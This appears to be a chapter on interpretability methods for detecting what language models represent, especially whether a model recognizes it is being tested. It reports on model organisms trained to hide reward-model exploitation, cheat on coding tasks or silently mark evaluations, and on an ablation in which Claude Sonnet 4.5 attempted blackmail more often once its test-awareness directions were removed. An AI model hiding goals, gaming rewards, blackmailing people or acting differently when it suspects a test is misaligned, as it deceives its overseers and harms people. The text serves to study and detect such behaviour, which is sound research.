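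Because probabilities saturate at both ends, any vector that raises the log-odds steadily with strength produces an S-shaped probability curve, including the gradient for a control label. The S shape alone is therefore not evidence that the vector carries a concept, and researchers should compare the slopes of the log-odds curves for the real vector and the controls.

### Steering as a change in prior odds

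Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turn this pattern into a theory. In Bayesian reasoning, the log-odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence are the log-odds before it plus a term for the strength of the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues propose that examples in the prompt act as evidence for a concept, while a steering vector changes the prior odds. Their formula for the log-odds is

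$$\log o = am + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $m$ is the steering strength, $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt, and $b$ is the starting point with no steering or examples. The constants $a$ and $\gamma$ determine how strongly steering and examples act, respectively, and $\alpha$ makes each further example count for less than the one before.

The important prediction is that the effects of examples and steering add up in log-odds. With the invented values $a = 2$, $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, 16 examples and no steering give log-odds of −2, so the probability of the concept is 0.12. Each unit of steering adds 2 to the log-odds, which raises the probability to 0.50 at strength 1 and 0.88 at strength 2. The log-odds reach zero at 36 examples without steering, 16 at strength 1 and 4 at strength 2, and with more examples than that the concept is more likely than not.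 Behavior can therefore change abruptly even though the log-odds change at a constant rate as steering increases.

To test this, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements, after up to 128 examples answered in the manner of a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. The persona's answer was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the rest, so a general preference for "Yes" can't explain the results. They steered with difference-of-means vectors at 29 strengths and fitted the four constants for each persona. Predictions for strengths left out of the fit correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98 on average, and the predicted crossover points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. Results were similar for two other models of about this size, although one had a lower crossover correlation, 0.91.

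A correlation of 0.98 is easier to reach here than it seems, because the model adopted the personas after relatively few examples and many of the values are close to 1. The formula also fits the crossover points, which are a stricter test. This is good evidence that the effects of steering and prompting add in log-odds within a limited range.

With very strong steering, however, the probability of the persona's answer returned to about 0.5 even after many examples, at a strength that differed between personas. Steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini. The researchers fitted the formula to averages over 100 sets of examples, so it may not describe a single conversation. They studied mainly concepts with two alternatives and used one method of making vectors.

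The word "belief" in their title also rests on the assumption that the probability of a persona's answer equals the model's belief in the persona. The good fit supports the arithmetic, but it can't distinguish a change in the model's belief about who it is from a greater tendency to give such answers.

In the accounting case, the theory lets the researcher express effect size by measuring how many units of steering change the answer as much as adding the audit log passage does. If the effects of steering and the passage aren't additive in log-odds, a single number for the vector's effect won't apply to other conversations.

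### Controls in the injected-thought experiments

Lindsey (2026) used several of these controls in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* to study whether Claude models can notice changes to their own activations. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its network, asked whether it detected anything, and added a concept vector for a word such as "dust" while it answered. A trial counted as a success if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, named the concept correctly and stayed coherent. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials.

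When nothing was injected, none of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. This rules out a habit of answering "yes", although zero out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The control was necessary because some versions of the models trained to avoid refusals often claimed to detect thoughts that weren't there. Base models, which have had no training as assistants, often did the same, and their false reports were at least as common as their correct ones.

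Random vectors made the model report a thought only when they were as long as a concept vector at four times the usual strength, and then in 9 of 100 trials. This 9% is not directly comparable with the 20%, because a random vector has no correct name and its trials can only count detection. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals at an intermediate strength, with no pattern in the words the model named. So the model may partly be reporting that something is unusual, whatever the vector encodes. Correct naming is stronger evidence, because a guess would rarely be correct.

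Lindsey also injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer is no. The rate of "yes" did not increase, which counts against the idea that the vectors simply turn denials into agreement. But counting answers can miss a general push towards "yes". Suppose the log-odds of "yes" are −8 for an absurd question and −3 for the question about injected thoughts. Adding 4 to both would reverse only the second answer. Comparing log-odds, or using unrelated questions about which the model is equally unsure, would reveal such a push.

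The results also varied with the question. When he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the rate of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had recognized the concept. Counting only the affirmative answers would have greatly overstated how often it did.

### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Researchers often interpret a gradient by finding the sparse autoencoder features that point in the most similar direction, as in the refusal experiment with "hugging a person". *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such features depend on training by comparing normally trained autoencoders with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values.

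| Measure | Fully trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a language model's descriptions of the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of concept detection with selected features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baseline that came closest to full training was only partly random. Each feature's direction could move away from its random start as long as the cosine between them stayed at or above 0.8, which left up to 36% of the squared length free to learn. With the directions fixed at their random starts, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training, so the learned directions matter for editing. For concept detection, however, fixed random directions were as accurate as trained ones in at least one setting.

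The size of the dictionary explains much of this. The autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 features in a space of 2,304 dimensions. A typical random feature has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given vector, but the best match among 73,728 has a cosine of about 0.09. A search through so many features will always find one with an unusually high cosine, and a readable description makes that feature look meaningful. To control for this, a researcher can run the same search with the gradients for control labels and have someone judge the descriptions without knowing which label they came from.

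Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as proof that the method fails. If an autoencoder clearly beat the baselines, that would be better evidence that it had learned real features.

### A worked audit

The numbers in this audit are invented. A researcher claims that the model represents whether a conversation is a test, and that this representation affects how the model treats the audit log. The vector is the polarity-corrected gradient for "test", averaged over 200 conversations.

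The first part of the claim is that the activations contain information about tests. The researcher uses the vector to score 100 tests and 100 ordinary conversations and gets an AUROC of 0.91, with a 95% interval of 0.87 to 0.95. Shuffled labels give 0.42 to 0.58, so noise doesn't explain the result. But the same procedure on an untrained model gives 0.70, and a text-only classifier gets 0.88. The researcher therefore collects new conversations in which tests and ordinary use have the same formats. The vector's AUROC falls to 0.66 (0.58 to 0.74) and the text-only classifier's to 0.53, which leaves a difference of 0.13 (0.03 to 0.23) between them. The activations probably contain some information about tests beyond the format, but much less than the first result suggested.

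The second part is about use. The outcome is the log-odds that the model leaves the audit log on instead of switching it off. The researcher did not take the gradient of this quantity. A positive effect means more caution.

| Comparison | Effect of the "test" vector | Effect of the control | What remains | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest setting, tuning conversations | 2.10 | – | 2.10 | – |
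| Best setting with fluent text, tuning conversations | 1.50 | – | 1.50 | – |
| Same setting, 50 new conversations | 1.20 | – | 1.20 | 0.96 to 1.44 |
| Random vectors of equal length | 1.20 | 0.02 | 1.18 | 0.94 to 1.42 |
| Differences between real activations | 1.20 | 0.15 | 1.05 | 0.81 to 1.29 |
| Gradients for 39 control labels | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| Same excess on unrelated choices | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.02 to 0.68 |

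The first two rows have no interval because the researcher used those conversations to choose the setting. Each of the next rows compares the same effect of 1.20 with a different control. Subtracting the controls one after another would count the disturbance from a random vector twice, since the control gradients already include it. The last row is the excess of 0.70 over the control gradients minus the corresponding excess on choices unrelated to the log, such as whether to delete a duplicate file.

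Random vectors remove almost nothing, as the geometry predicts, while the control gradients remove nearly half. One of the 39 control gradients had an effect of at least 1.20, so the p-value is (1 + 1)/(39 + 1), or 0.05. If that gradient's label is "exercise", it was a poor control, because an exercise is a kind of test. But the researcher can't drop it after seeing the result without also reviewing the labels that had small effects.

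If the probability of leaving the log on starts at 0.5, a shift of 1.20 would raise it to 0.77 and a shift of 0.35 to 0.59. The intervals account for variation between conversations and between control labels, but not between templates, so another set of templates could move the last estimate below zero. The researcher can reasonably say that the vector makes the model more cautious about the log, and that control gradients do so less. There is only weak evidence that this caution comes from the model treating the conversation as a test.

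The steering runs take about 12,000 forward passes for 239 control vectors and 50 conversations, plus a similar number for the unrelated choices. Computing the control gradients adds about 16,000 backward passes if each label has two polarities and one template. This much compute is manageable for an open model of moderate size.

### When an intervention has no effect

Negative results need controls as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network with two internal parts, each of which copies the input, and an output that is on if either part is on. Switching off one part doesn't change the output, because the other is sufficient, even though both contribute to it. Large networks contain many such backups. If removing the "test" direction at one layer leaves the model's behavior unchanged, later layers may have recovered the information from another position.

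As a positive control, the researcher applies the same intervention, at the same layer and strength, to something the model certainly uses, such as the client's name when the task is to address a letter. If removing the name's direction doesn't change the letter either, the method is too weak for its failure on "test" to be informative. The researcher can then separate the two routes by switching off both, or by holding one fixed while changing the other.

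### Minimum controls for each claim

Stronger claims need more controls. The following table gives a reasonable minimum for each.

| Claim | Minimum controls |
|---|---|
| This direction changes this answer | Random vectors of equal length; steps in both directions; a fluency check |
| The activations contain information about the concept | New conversations, split by prompt; shuffled class labels; a text-only classifier; classes matched for format |
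| The model computes that information | All the controls for the previous claim; the same procedure on an untrained model |
| The model uses the concept in its behavior | Differences between real activations; gradients for at least 19 control labels, compared on an outcome that nobody differentiated; unrelated questions; a full dose-response curve; layer and strength chosen on separate data |
| The model believes that the concept applies | All of these controls, over several templates and several kinds of behavior; a trial of the whole procedure on models whose hidden content is known |

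## Testing the probe on models whose hidden content is known

Controls can rule out other explanations for a probe's score, but measuring how often the probe is right requires cases where the researcher already knows the answer. Nobody can look up whether an ordinary model believes the accounting conversation is a test, so researchers train models to have a particular secret, goal or belief. They call these models "model organisms", by analogy with the flies and mice that biologists study. A good probe should detect the content in the model organism, but not in a matched model or on matched inputs where the content is absent.

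### How the test works

For the accounting case, a researcher could fine-tune one model on documents explaining that file names ending in "-q7" mark a test, and a second model on similar documents explaining that the ending marks files from a branch office. The researcher would then run the probe on both models, with and without the ending in the conversation.

| What the ending means to the model | Score without it | Score with it | Change |
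|---|---|---|---|
| A test | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| A branch office | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

An odd file name raises the score by 0.4 even in the model that doesn't associate it with tests. The other 0.7 of the first model's increase comes from what it learned about the ending.

The researcher has to choose a threshold to decide from the probe's scores which cases contain the concept. A false positive is a case that scores above the threshold but lacks the concept, and a false negative is one that scores below it but contains the concept. The AUROC summarizes the probe's performance across all thresholds.

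A probe can have a high AUC and still miss many cases. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on eight model organisms that lie about a hidden goal. One kind of probe had a median AUC of 0.91, but at a threshold meant to flag no more than 2% of honest answers, it caught only 40% of the lies. Suppose a probe for "test" also caught 40% of real cases, with a 2% false alarm rate, and a model suspected a test in 1 conversation out of 100. In 10,000 conversations, the probe would catch 40 of the 100 real cases and raise 198 false alarms, so about five in six alarms would be false.

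### Secrets and goals that never change

The simplest model organisms have the same hidden content in every conversation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* uses 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, each fine-tuned to play a guessing game with a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon". There are five words, with four copies for each. Half of the copies learned to give hints without saying the word, and the other half learned to refuse when asked for it.

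Linear probes could identify the secret word in these models almost perfectly, even while the model was answering an unrelated request and even in settings where the logit lens didn't rank the word highly. The researchers applied the logit lens to the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' mean activations. The word ranked high when the model was giving hints and lower during refusals and unrelated answers. In some settings, mainly for the copies that had learned to refuse, its rank was about as low as in a baseline with shuffled labels.

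But the comparison favored the probes. Examples from the same copy appeared in both their training and test data, so a probe could have learned to recognize the copy instead of the word. Each word had four copies, so a stricter test would train the probes on three and test them on the fourth. The result also doesn't show that the Jacobian lens or a single gradient would miss the word.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested the Jacobian lens on two model organisms with matched baselines. One had learned to exploit biases in reward models, the automatic graders used in training, and to hide this from users. At the start of its responses, "reward" and "bias" consistently appeared among the lens's top 25 words in the middle layers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared on any prompt in a baseline model without the hidden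 goal, and the logit lens found neither in the organism.

The lens therefore separated the model with the goal from the one without it. We can't use it to tell when the goal matters, because the words also appeared when the model was given a multiplication problem with nothing to exploit. The researchers also knew which words to look for. An investigator who didn't would have to notice "reward" in a list with "chat", "assistant" and "prompt".

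The other organism had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared in its readouts but almost never in the baseline's. Much of this signal was already there after the model had trained on documents describing the cheats, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. So the lens may have partly detected the subject of those documents rather than an intention to deceive.

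### A model that marks the tests it recognizes

A probe for "Is this a test?" has to distinguish between conversations with the same model, so it needs an organism whose hidden content varies. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes one. The model writes a section sign (§) in its answer when it takes the prompt to be an evaluation, but its reasoning rarely mentions evaluation. The researchers built it from Qwen3.5-27B in three steps:

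1. They fine-tuned the model on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional company whose "X100" models write § whenever they believe someone is evaluating them.
2. The model now used the sign, but it also discussed evaluations at length in its reasoning. The researchers had another language model edit these discussions out, and trained on 5,000 of the edited examples.
3. They used 31,644 pairs of responses to train the model to prefer the edited reasoning, to write § in evaluations and to leave it out of ordinary chats.

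In the main experiments, a system prompt also told the model that it was an X100. The sign then appeared in 99.7% of answers to a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark and 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The sign depends on more than the format of the question. Telling the model that it was under evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%, and telling it that it was not under evaluation reduced the rate to below 1% on every benchmark where the researchers tried this.

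But it doesn't cover every kind of suspicion. The original model sometimes remarks that a prompt looks like a test question, and sometimes that the user seems to be testing its behavior. Across 3,176 prompts, the organism's sign had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the first kind of remark and −0.09 with the second. The organism mostly recognizes exam questions, but finding out whether a model is suspicious of a convenient audit log requires recognizing when a user seems to be testing the model's behavior.

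### Twenty-two readouts from groups of words

The researchers built all their detection methods on the original model, so none of them could learn what § means. For the Jacobian lens, they added up the probability that it gave to groups of words:

- The longest groups contained evaluation words such as "test", "exam", "graded", "audit" and "fake", and deployment words such as "production", "customer", "real" and "live".
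- The smallest groups contained only "evaluation" or "deployment", in one to three spellings.
- Another group contained "fictional" and "simulation", which Gurnee and colleagues had used, with 100 unrelated nouns such as "recipe" and "bicycle" as controls.

The researchers used these totals directly, subtracted the totals for the control words, or subtracted the totals for the deployment words from those for the evaluation words. This gave 22 readouts, each averaged over a range of layers taken from the earlier work. They applied each readout at 11 positions, from the first word of the user's message to 16 tokens into the answer, always before the sign appeared.

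The next table gives the AUC for predicting the sign at the last token before the model starts to reason, where most methods did best. It includes the best of ten linear probes and the best readout from an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

| Prompts | Evaluation minus deployment words | "Fictional" and "simulation" minus controls | Best probe | Activation oracle |
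|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations with a chatbot) | 0.821 | 0.676 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 | 0.542 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added cues) | 0.657 | 0.519 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (harmful tasks with hints of a test) | 0.516 | 0.446 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.531 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The BBH row is misleading because the first word of each prompt, either "Answer" or "Make", predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. When the model had read only that word of the user's message, the evaluation-minus-deployment readout had an AUC of 0.975 and the "fictional" readout had an AUC of 0.022, so both separated the prompts almost perfectly, in opposite directions. Without BBH, the medians in the table fall to 0.657 for the longer word groups, 0.527 for the best probe and 0.562 for the oracle.

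The researchers also applied the probes' layer selection to 12 neutral directions. At this position, the neutral directions averaged 0.523, but their 95th percentile was 0.692, higher than the best probe's 0.661. The lens's 0.717 is slightly higher than that, but it is the best of 242 combinations of readout and position, and the researchers picked it using the same labels they scored it on. The oracle's control is the original model, answering the same questions without the oracle's training. Its best readout had a median of 0.580, so the training added only about 0.05.

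The paper concludes that none of the methods is a reliable detector. Wrong labels could partly explain the poor results, since the sign may not always match what the model recognized. If a detector were perfect and a share $e$ of the labels in each group were wrong, its AUC would be $1 - e$. Wrong labels alone would explain an AUC of 0.717 only if 28% of the labels in each group were wrong. That seems high for exam questions, but it's plausible on Triggers, because the original model commented on the user's intent in 27% of those prompts, while the organism wrote the sign in only 4.8%.

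A steering experiment makes it more likely that the sign is related to the concept of evaluation. Adding a difference-of-means direction from 16 pairs of prompts to the activations raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.2%. But the same direction had AUCs of 0.443 to 0.494 on WildChat, EvalAwareBench and Triggers. As in the earlier comparisons of steering and detection, a direction can control a behavior without predicting it.

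### Evaluation awareness without an answer key

Gurnee and colleagues got much better results with the "fictional" and "simulation" readout on Claude Opus 4.6. They took 198 positions where another interpretability tool had detected unspoken awareness of an evaluation, and 594 where it hadn't. The readout separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.853, compared with its median of 0.531 on the organism.

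The two figures measure different things. For Opus 4.6, the labels came from a tool that turns activations into text descriptions, and nobody knew what the model had recognized. Two readouts of the same activations can agree because both are right or because both are wrong for the same reason. The models and prompts also differed. "Fictional" fits a staged story about a company much better than it fits an exam question, which is a real question even when it is part of a test. The organism's results are therefore poor evidence about how well the readout works on staged scenarios, and the Opus 4.6 results don't establish that it works there.

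Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether the score changed as expected. In all six sets of evaluations, it rose when they steered the model towards "test" and fell when they steered it towards "ordinary conversation". Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the score in all 11 sets, significantly in eight. Twelve of 16 evaluations scored higher than real coding sessions, and ten scored higher than real chats. In these experiments, the researchers knew what they had changed but not how the model interpreted it. A readout that only measured how artificial the text looks could also produce the results from the rewritten prompts and the comparisons with real use.

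Their ablation experiment had no known answer either. They removed the directions for a set of words about artificial situations while Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked through scenarios in which it could blackmail someone. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. This is decent evidence that the directions affect behavior, but removing the direction for "fictional" also makes the model less likely to write "fictional", and a model that hasn't written "this is a test" in its reasoning may act differently for that reason alone. Deleting such sentences from the reasoning without removing the directions would help show whether their absence explains the change in behavior.

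### An informal comparison with word counts

A commenter on an online forum described a test of the Jacobian lens on a Qwen2.5-7B model organism that follows hints in its prompts without saying so. The commenter knew when it had done so, and had fixed the analysis and the criterion for success in advance. On held-out data, the lens scored 0.746, apparently an AUC, and a classifier using only word frequencies scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the required margin, so the lens didn't pass.

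The test also included the same prompts without their hints, with the labels carried over from the hinted versions. A lens that detects only hint-following should score 0.5 on these prompts. The lens tested scored 0.591, with an interval of 0.532 to 0.659. This interval lies entirely above 0.5, although the commenter counts the result as chance. Some of the 0.746 therefore probably comes from the questions, for instance because the model follows hints more often on hard ones. The lens scored 0.620 with the model's written reasoning removed, hardly more than it did without hints.

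This is one person's account of one small organism, and nobody seems to have reviewed it, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Both checks are easy to reuse, though. In the accounting case, the researcher would count words in the same conversations and run the probe on copies of them with the suspicious passage removed, keeping the original labels.

### Facts implanted by fine-tuning

Another kind of model organism has learned something false. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted claims in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared using a persuasive system prompt, editing the weights directly, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that treat the claim as true.

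They then trained linear probes on general knowledge questions to tell true statements from false ones, and applied them to the implanted claims. After either prompting or document fine-tuning, the probes mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the correct fact as false, except for the most absurd claims. But fine-tuned models usually defended the claim when another model argued against it, while prompted models often gave it up. The probe's score therefore doesn't show whether a model will keep defending a claim when challenged.

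In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues examined whether any single direction could separate implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics that they hadn't implanted. They tested each topic with a probe trained on the other 59. The probes detected most of the falsehoods. Among those implanted by document fine-tuning, they missed all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

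The implanted true facts are an important control, because without them the probe could learn to recognize material from synthetic documents. When the researchers left them out, the probe detected the falsehoods about earlier events more easily. Even with the control, the probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, which may have affected how the model represents the claims in them. The researchers point out that a model can represent a claim differently without disbelieving it.

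Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, use the Jacobian lens for a similar purpose. They tried to make Qwen3-8B accept any new fact placed inside a special tag by fine-tuning it on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, each document preceded by its fact in that tag. To check whether the model privately rejected a fact, they measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the lens while the model answered.

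| Model | Fact | "False" words in the lens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False, in the tag | Well above the level without a fact |
| Fine-tuned on one false fact | That fact | Low |
| Fine-tuned on one false fact | A different false fact | High |
| Fine-tuned to accept tagged facts | New false fact, in the tag | Low, as for true facts |

The first three rows are a good test of the readout. It detects rejection where we would expect it, and fine-tuning alone doesn't stop it from working, even though the researchers fitted the lens only on the original model. Where a model would have refused to repeat the fact, they had it read an answer written by the model that accepts tagged facts, so that the refusal alone couldn't produce the "false" words.

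The last row is weaker evidence that the model accepts the new fact. Training on thousands of tagged documents may have taught it to stop flagging anything inside the tag as false, which would lower the readout whether or not it accepts the content. The same false statements gave lower readings outside the tag than in the original model, but the readings were near zero only inside it. Reading the lens when the model abandons a tagged fact under pressure, as it often did with the most absurd ones, would help check this. If "false" words don't appear even then, the readout has stopped working for tagged facts.

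### Does trained-in content resemble ordinary content?

Testing a probe on model organisms is only useful if the implanted content resembles what a model acquires in ordinary training. Implanted content may be easier to detect, because fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave traces on unrelated inputs. For example, "reward" appeared in the readout for a multiplication. Slocum and colleagues mixed ordinary web pages into their training data and put a tag before each synthetic document because their models otherwise brought up the implanted fact in unrelated answers. The § organism was trained without the tag so that its behavior would appear on a wide range of inputs.

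Trained-in content can also be harder to detect. An organism might learn to go straight from multiple-choice formatting to the section sign without using the concept of a test. A probe for that concept would then correctly find nothing. Training a model not to mention evaluations may also weaken the directions that lead to words like "test", and a concept gradient relies on those directions.

Fine-tuning can also damage related concepts. Sutradhar and Roger measured how well models distinguish real things from fictional or invented ones. Models fine-tuned on a single false fact lost much of this ability, while the model trained on many tagged facts kept most of it. A readout based on the word "fictional" could therefore work on an ordinary model but fail on an organism, because fine-tuning changed what the organism treats as fictional.

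According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), the training recipe greatly affects how readable an organism is. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that the logit lens tended to work better on more natural organisms. In one case, retraining made the organism more capable and its reasoning more natural, and the accuracy of recovering its hidden rule from the readouts rose from 0.56 to 0.76. Poor results on a crude organism therefore don't always mean that a probe would fail on an ordinary model.

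Researchers should test a probe on several organisms made with different recipes, and hold some back until they have fixed the label words, layer and threshold. The organisms should also have learned the kind of recognition the researchers care about. None of these studies tested the gradient of "Yes" against "No" from a single conversation, and the § organism would be a reasonable place to start. But a high AUC there would mainly show that the gradient can detect when a model recognizes an exam question. For the audit log, the researcher would need an organism that has learned to recognize staged situations.

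## Deciding whether a measured representation is a belief

Even if a gradient probe for "test" worked on every model organism, it could still be unclear whether an ordinary model *believes* that it is in a test. Whether the content the probe detects is a belief depends on what that content does inside the model and on what "belief" means, and people disagree about both. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, notes that some people find it almost obvious that language models have beliefs, while others think the idea is a category error.

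In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them overall, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

### Turning the criteria into tests

The score of a new conversation is the inner product of the averaged "test" vector from the worked audit and the activation at the last word before any query. A researcher can turn scores into probabilities by calibrating them on conversations known to be tests or ordinary use.

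Accuracy requires the score to be right where the model ought to know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein require this because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. They don't require accuracy on every subject, just as someone interpreting an unknown language would start with whether it is raining and leave monetary policy for later. In the running example, the fair cases are those with clear evidence, such as a folder containing a grading script. Well-disguised tests are excluded because they give the model no evidence, so a low score would be a reasonable mistake.

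Published probes partly meet this criterion. One probe in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. The second probe in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained on data that combined each purpose with each format, misclassified only 7.2% of benchmark-style real requests as evaluations. But every real request, rewritten or not, came from one collection of chatbot conversations, so this probe may have learned to recognize that collection.

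Coherence requires the scores to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a claim is paraphrased. The method must also work for combinations of claims. Suppose the calibrated scores give "this is a test" a probability of 0.7 and "someone planted the audit log file" 0.6. The probability that both are true must lie between 0.3 and 0.6, so a score of 0.75 for the combined claim would be incoherent. A researcher can check this without knowing whether either claim is true.

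The polarity correction makes a gradient probe's vectors for "test" and "real" exact opposites. A negation test is therefore informative only if it uses wording that was not used in the correction, such as "Is it false that someone is evaluating you?"

Uniformity requires the same readout to work across subjects. A researcher could build the vector from accounting and programming conversations, then apply it with the same threshold to medical advice and customer service. If the vector still separated the classes but with the opposite sign, Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as a different code. They call uniformity a pragmatic criterion. A uniform representation lets researchers read beliefs on subjects where they have no answer key. Better methods might reveal uniformity where a single vector doesn't.

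The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation as it would on a belief. This is the hardest criterion to test because behavior also depends on goals. Truthful and deceptive models both benefit from true beliefs but act on them differently, so we can't assume that suspecting a test should make a model more careful. One solution is to tell the model in a credible system prompt that the conversation is a test, then record changes in whether it leaves the audit log on, asks for permission, and admits its mistakes. Steering with the "test" vector should reproduce this pattern of changes better than steering with control vectors does. A vector that changes only the answer to "Is this a test?" fails the criterion, even if its effect on that answer is large.

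No single criterion is enough. On any dataset with reliable labels, being true coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online, and many of those properties are also roughly coherent.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

The criteria grew out of a failed attempt to read beliefs from activations. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on labeled statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and the probes were highly accurate. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the statements contained no negations. They report in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that adding sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly" reduced accuracy on common facts from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences.

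In an invented example of a probe doing this badly, each activation has two numbers. The first encodes whether the whole statement is true. The second varies more and encodes whether the statement would be true without the "not".

| Statement | Activation | Score with (1, 1.5) | Score with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | (1, 1.5) | 3.25 | 1 |
| Paris is the capital of Italy. | (−1, −1.5) | −3.25 | −1 |
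| Paris is not the capital of Italy. | (1, −1.5) | −1.25 | 1 |
| Paris is not the capital of France. | (−1, 1.5) | 1.25 | −1 |

A difference of means over the first two rows points along (1, 1.5). This direction classifies both rows correctly but misclassifies both negated statements, because it mostly measures whether "Paris", "capital" and "France" go together. Data with both kinds of statement would give (1, 0), which classifies all four correctly.

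Later work suggests that something similar happens in real models. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used cleaner datasets of simple statements and found that the direction separating true from false differed between affirmative and negated statements about cities. One of Marks and Tegmark's hypotheses was that models represent the truth of various types of statement without a single feature for truth. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Bürger and colleagues, whose classifier reached 94% accuracy on unambiguous truths and lies using processed activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B.

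The early failures are therefore stronger evidence that the training data was flawed than that models don't represent truth. But the 94% figure covers only clear cases, where truth and familiarity are hard to separate. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that internal states mainly reflect knowledge recall, not truthfulness.

A gradient for "test" could have the same weakness if the word never appears in a denial. In the accounting case, the researcher should add some conversations that contain the true statement "This is not a test" and others that give strong evidence of a test without using the word. A detector of the word would score the denials higher than the conversations that avoid it.

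### Probes trained to be consistent

Contrast-Consistent Search, or CCS, tries to find beliefs without any truth labels. Burns and colleagues introduced it in 2022. The researcher appends "Yes" and then "No" to each statement, stores both activations, and trains a linear probe to give them scores $p^+$ and $p^-$ that minimize

$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is smallest when the scores add up to 1, and the second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The second term also makes the scores unsuitable as degrees of belief. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001, so training pushes scores toward 0 and 1 no matter how unsure the model is.

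CCS turns coherence into a training objective, and Levinstein and Herrmann found that its probes were also fragile when they rephrased sentences with negations. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, developed a more thorough test of this and ran it on 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. They paired harmful statements, such as stereotypes, with safe statements that contradicted them. For a safe statement $A$ and a harmful one $B$, their contradiction index is

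$$\text{CI} = p(A^+)\,p(B^+) + p(A^-)\,p(B^-).$$

The contradiction index is 0 if the probe fully accepts one statement and rejects the other, and 1 if it fully accepts both. A second measure, polar consistency, compares accepting $A$ with rejecting $B$ and is negative when the "Yes" and "No" versions favor opposite statements. Polar consistency is close to zero for a coherent probe, but also for one that always outputs 0.5, so it is informative only alongside the contradiction index.

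As a control, the researchers replaced every "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", so the paired statements no longer contradicted each other. In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by 0.27 and the contradiction index by 0.32 on average. The two measures differed by only 0.03 and 0.07 between strict negations and looser contradictions. "Not" was also about equally common in harmful and safe statements, so a probe couldn't tell them apart by the word's presence alone. These results are good evidence that the probes responded to what "not" means.

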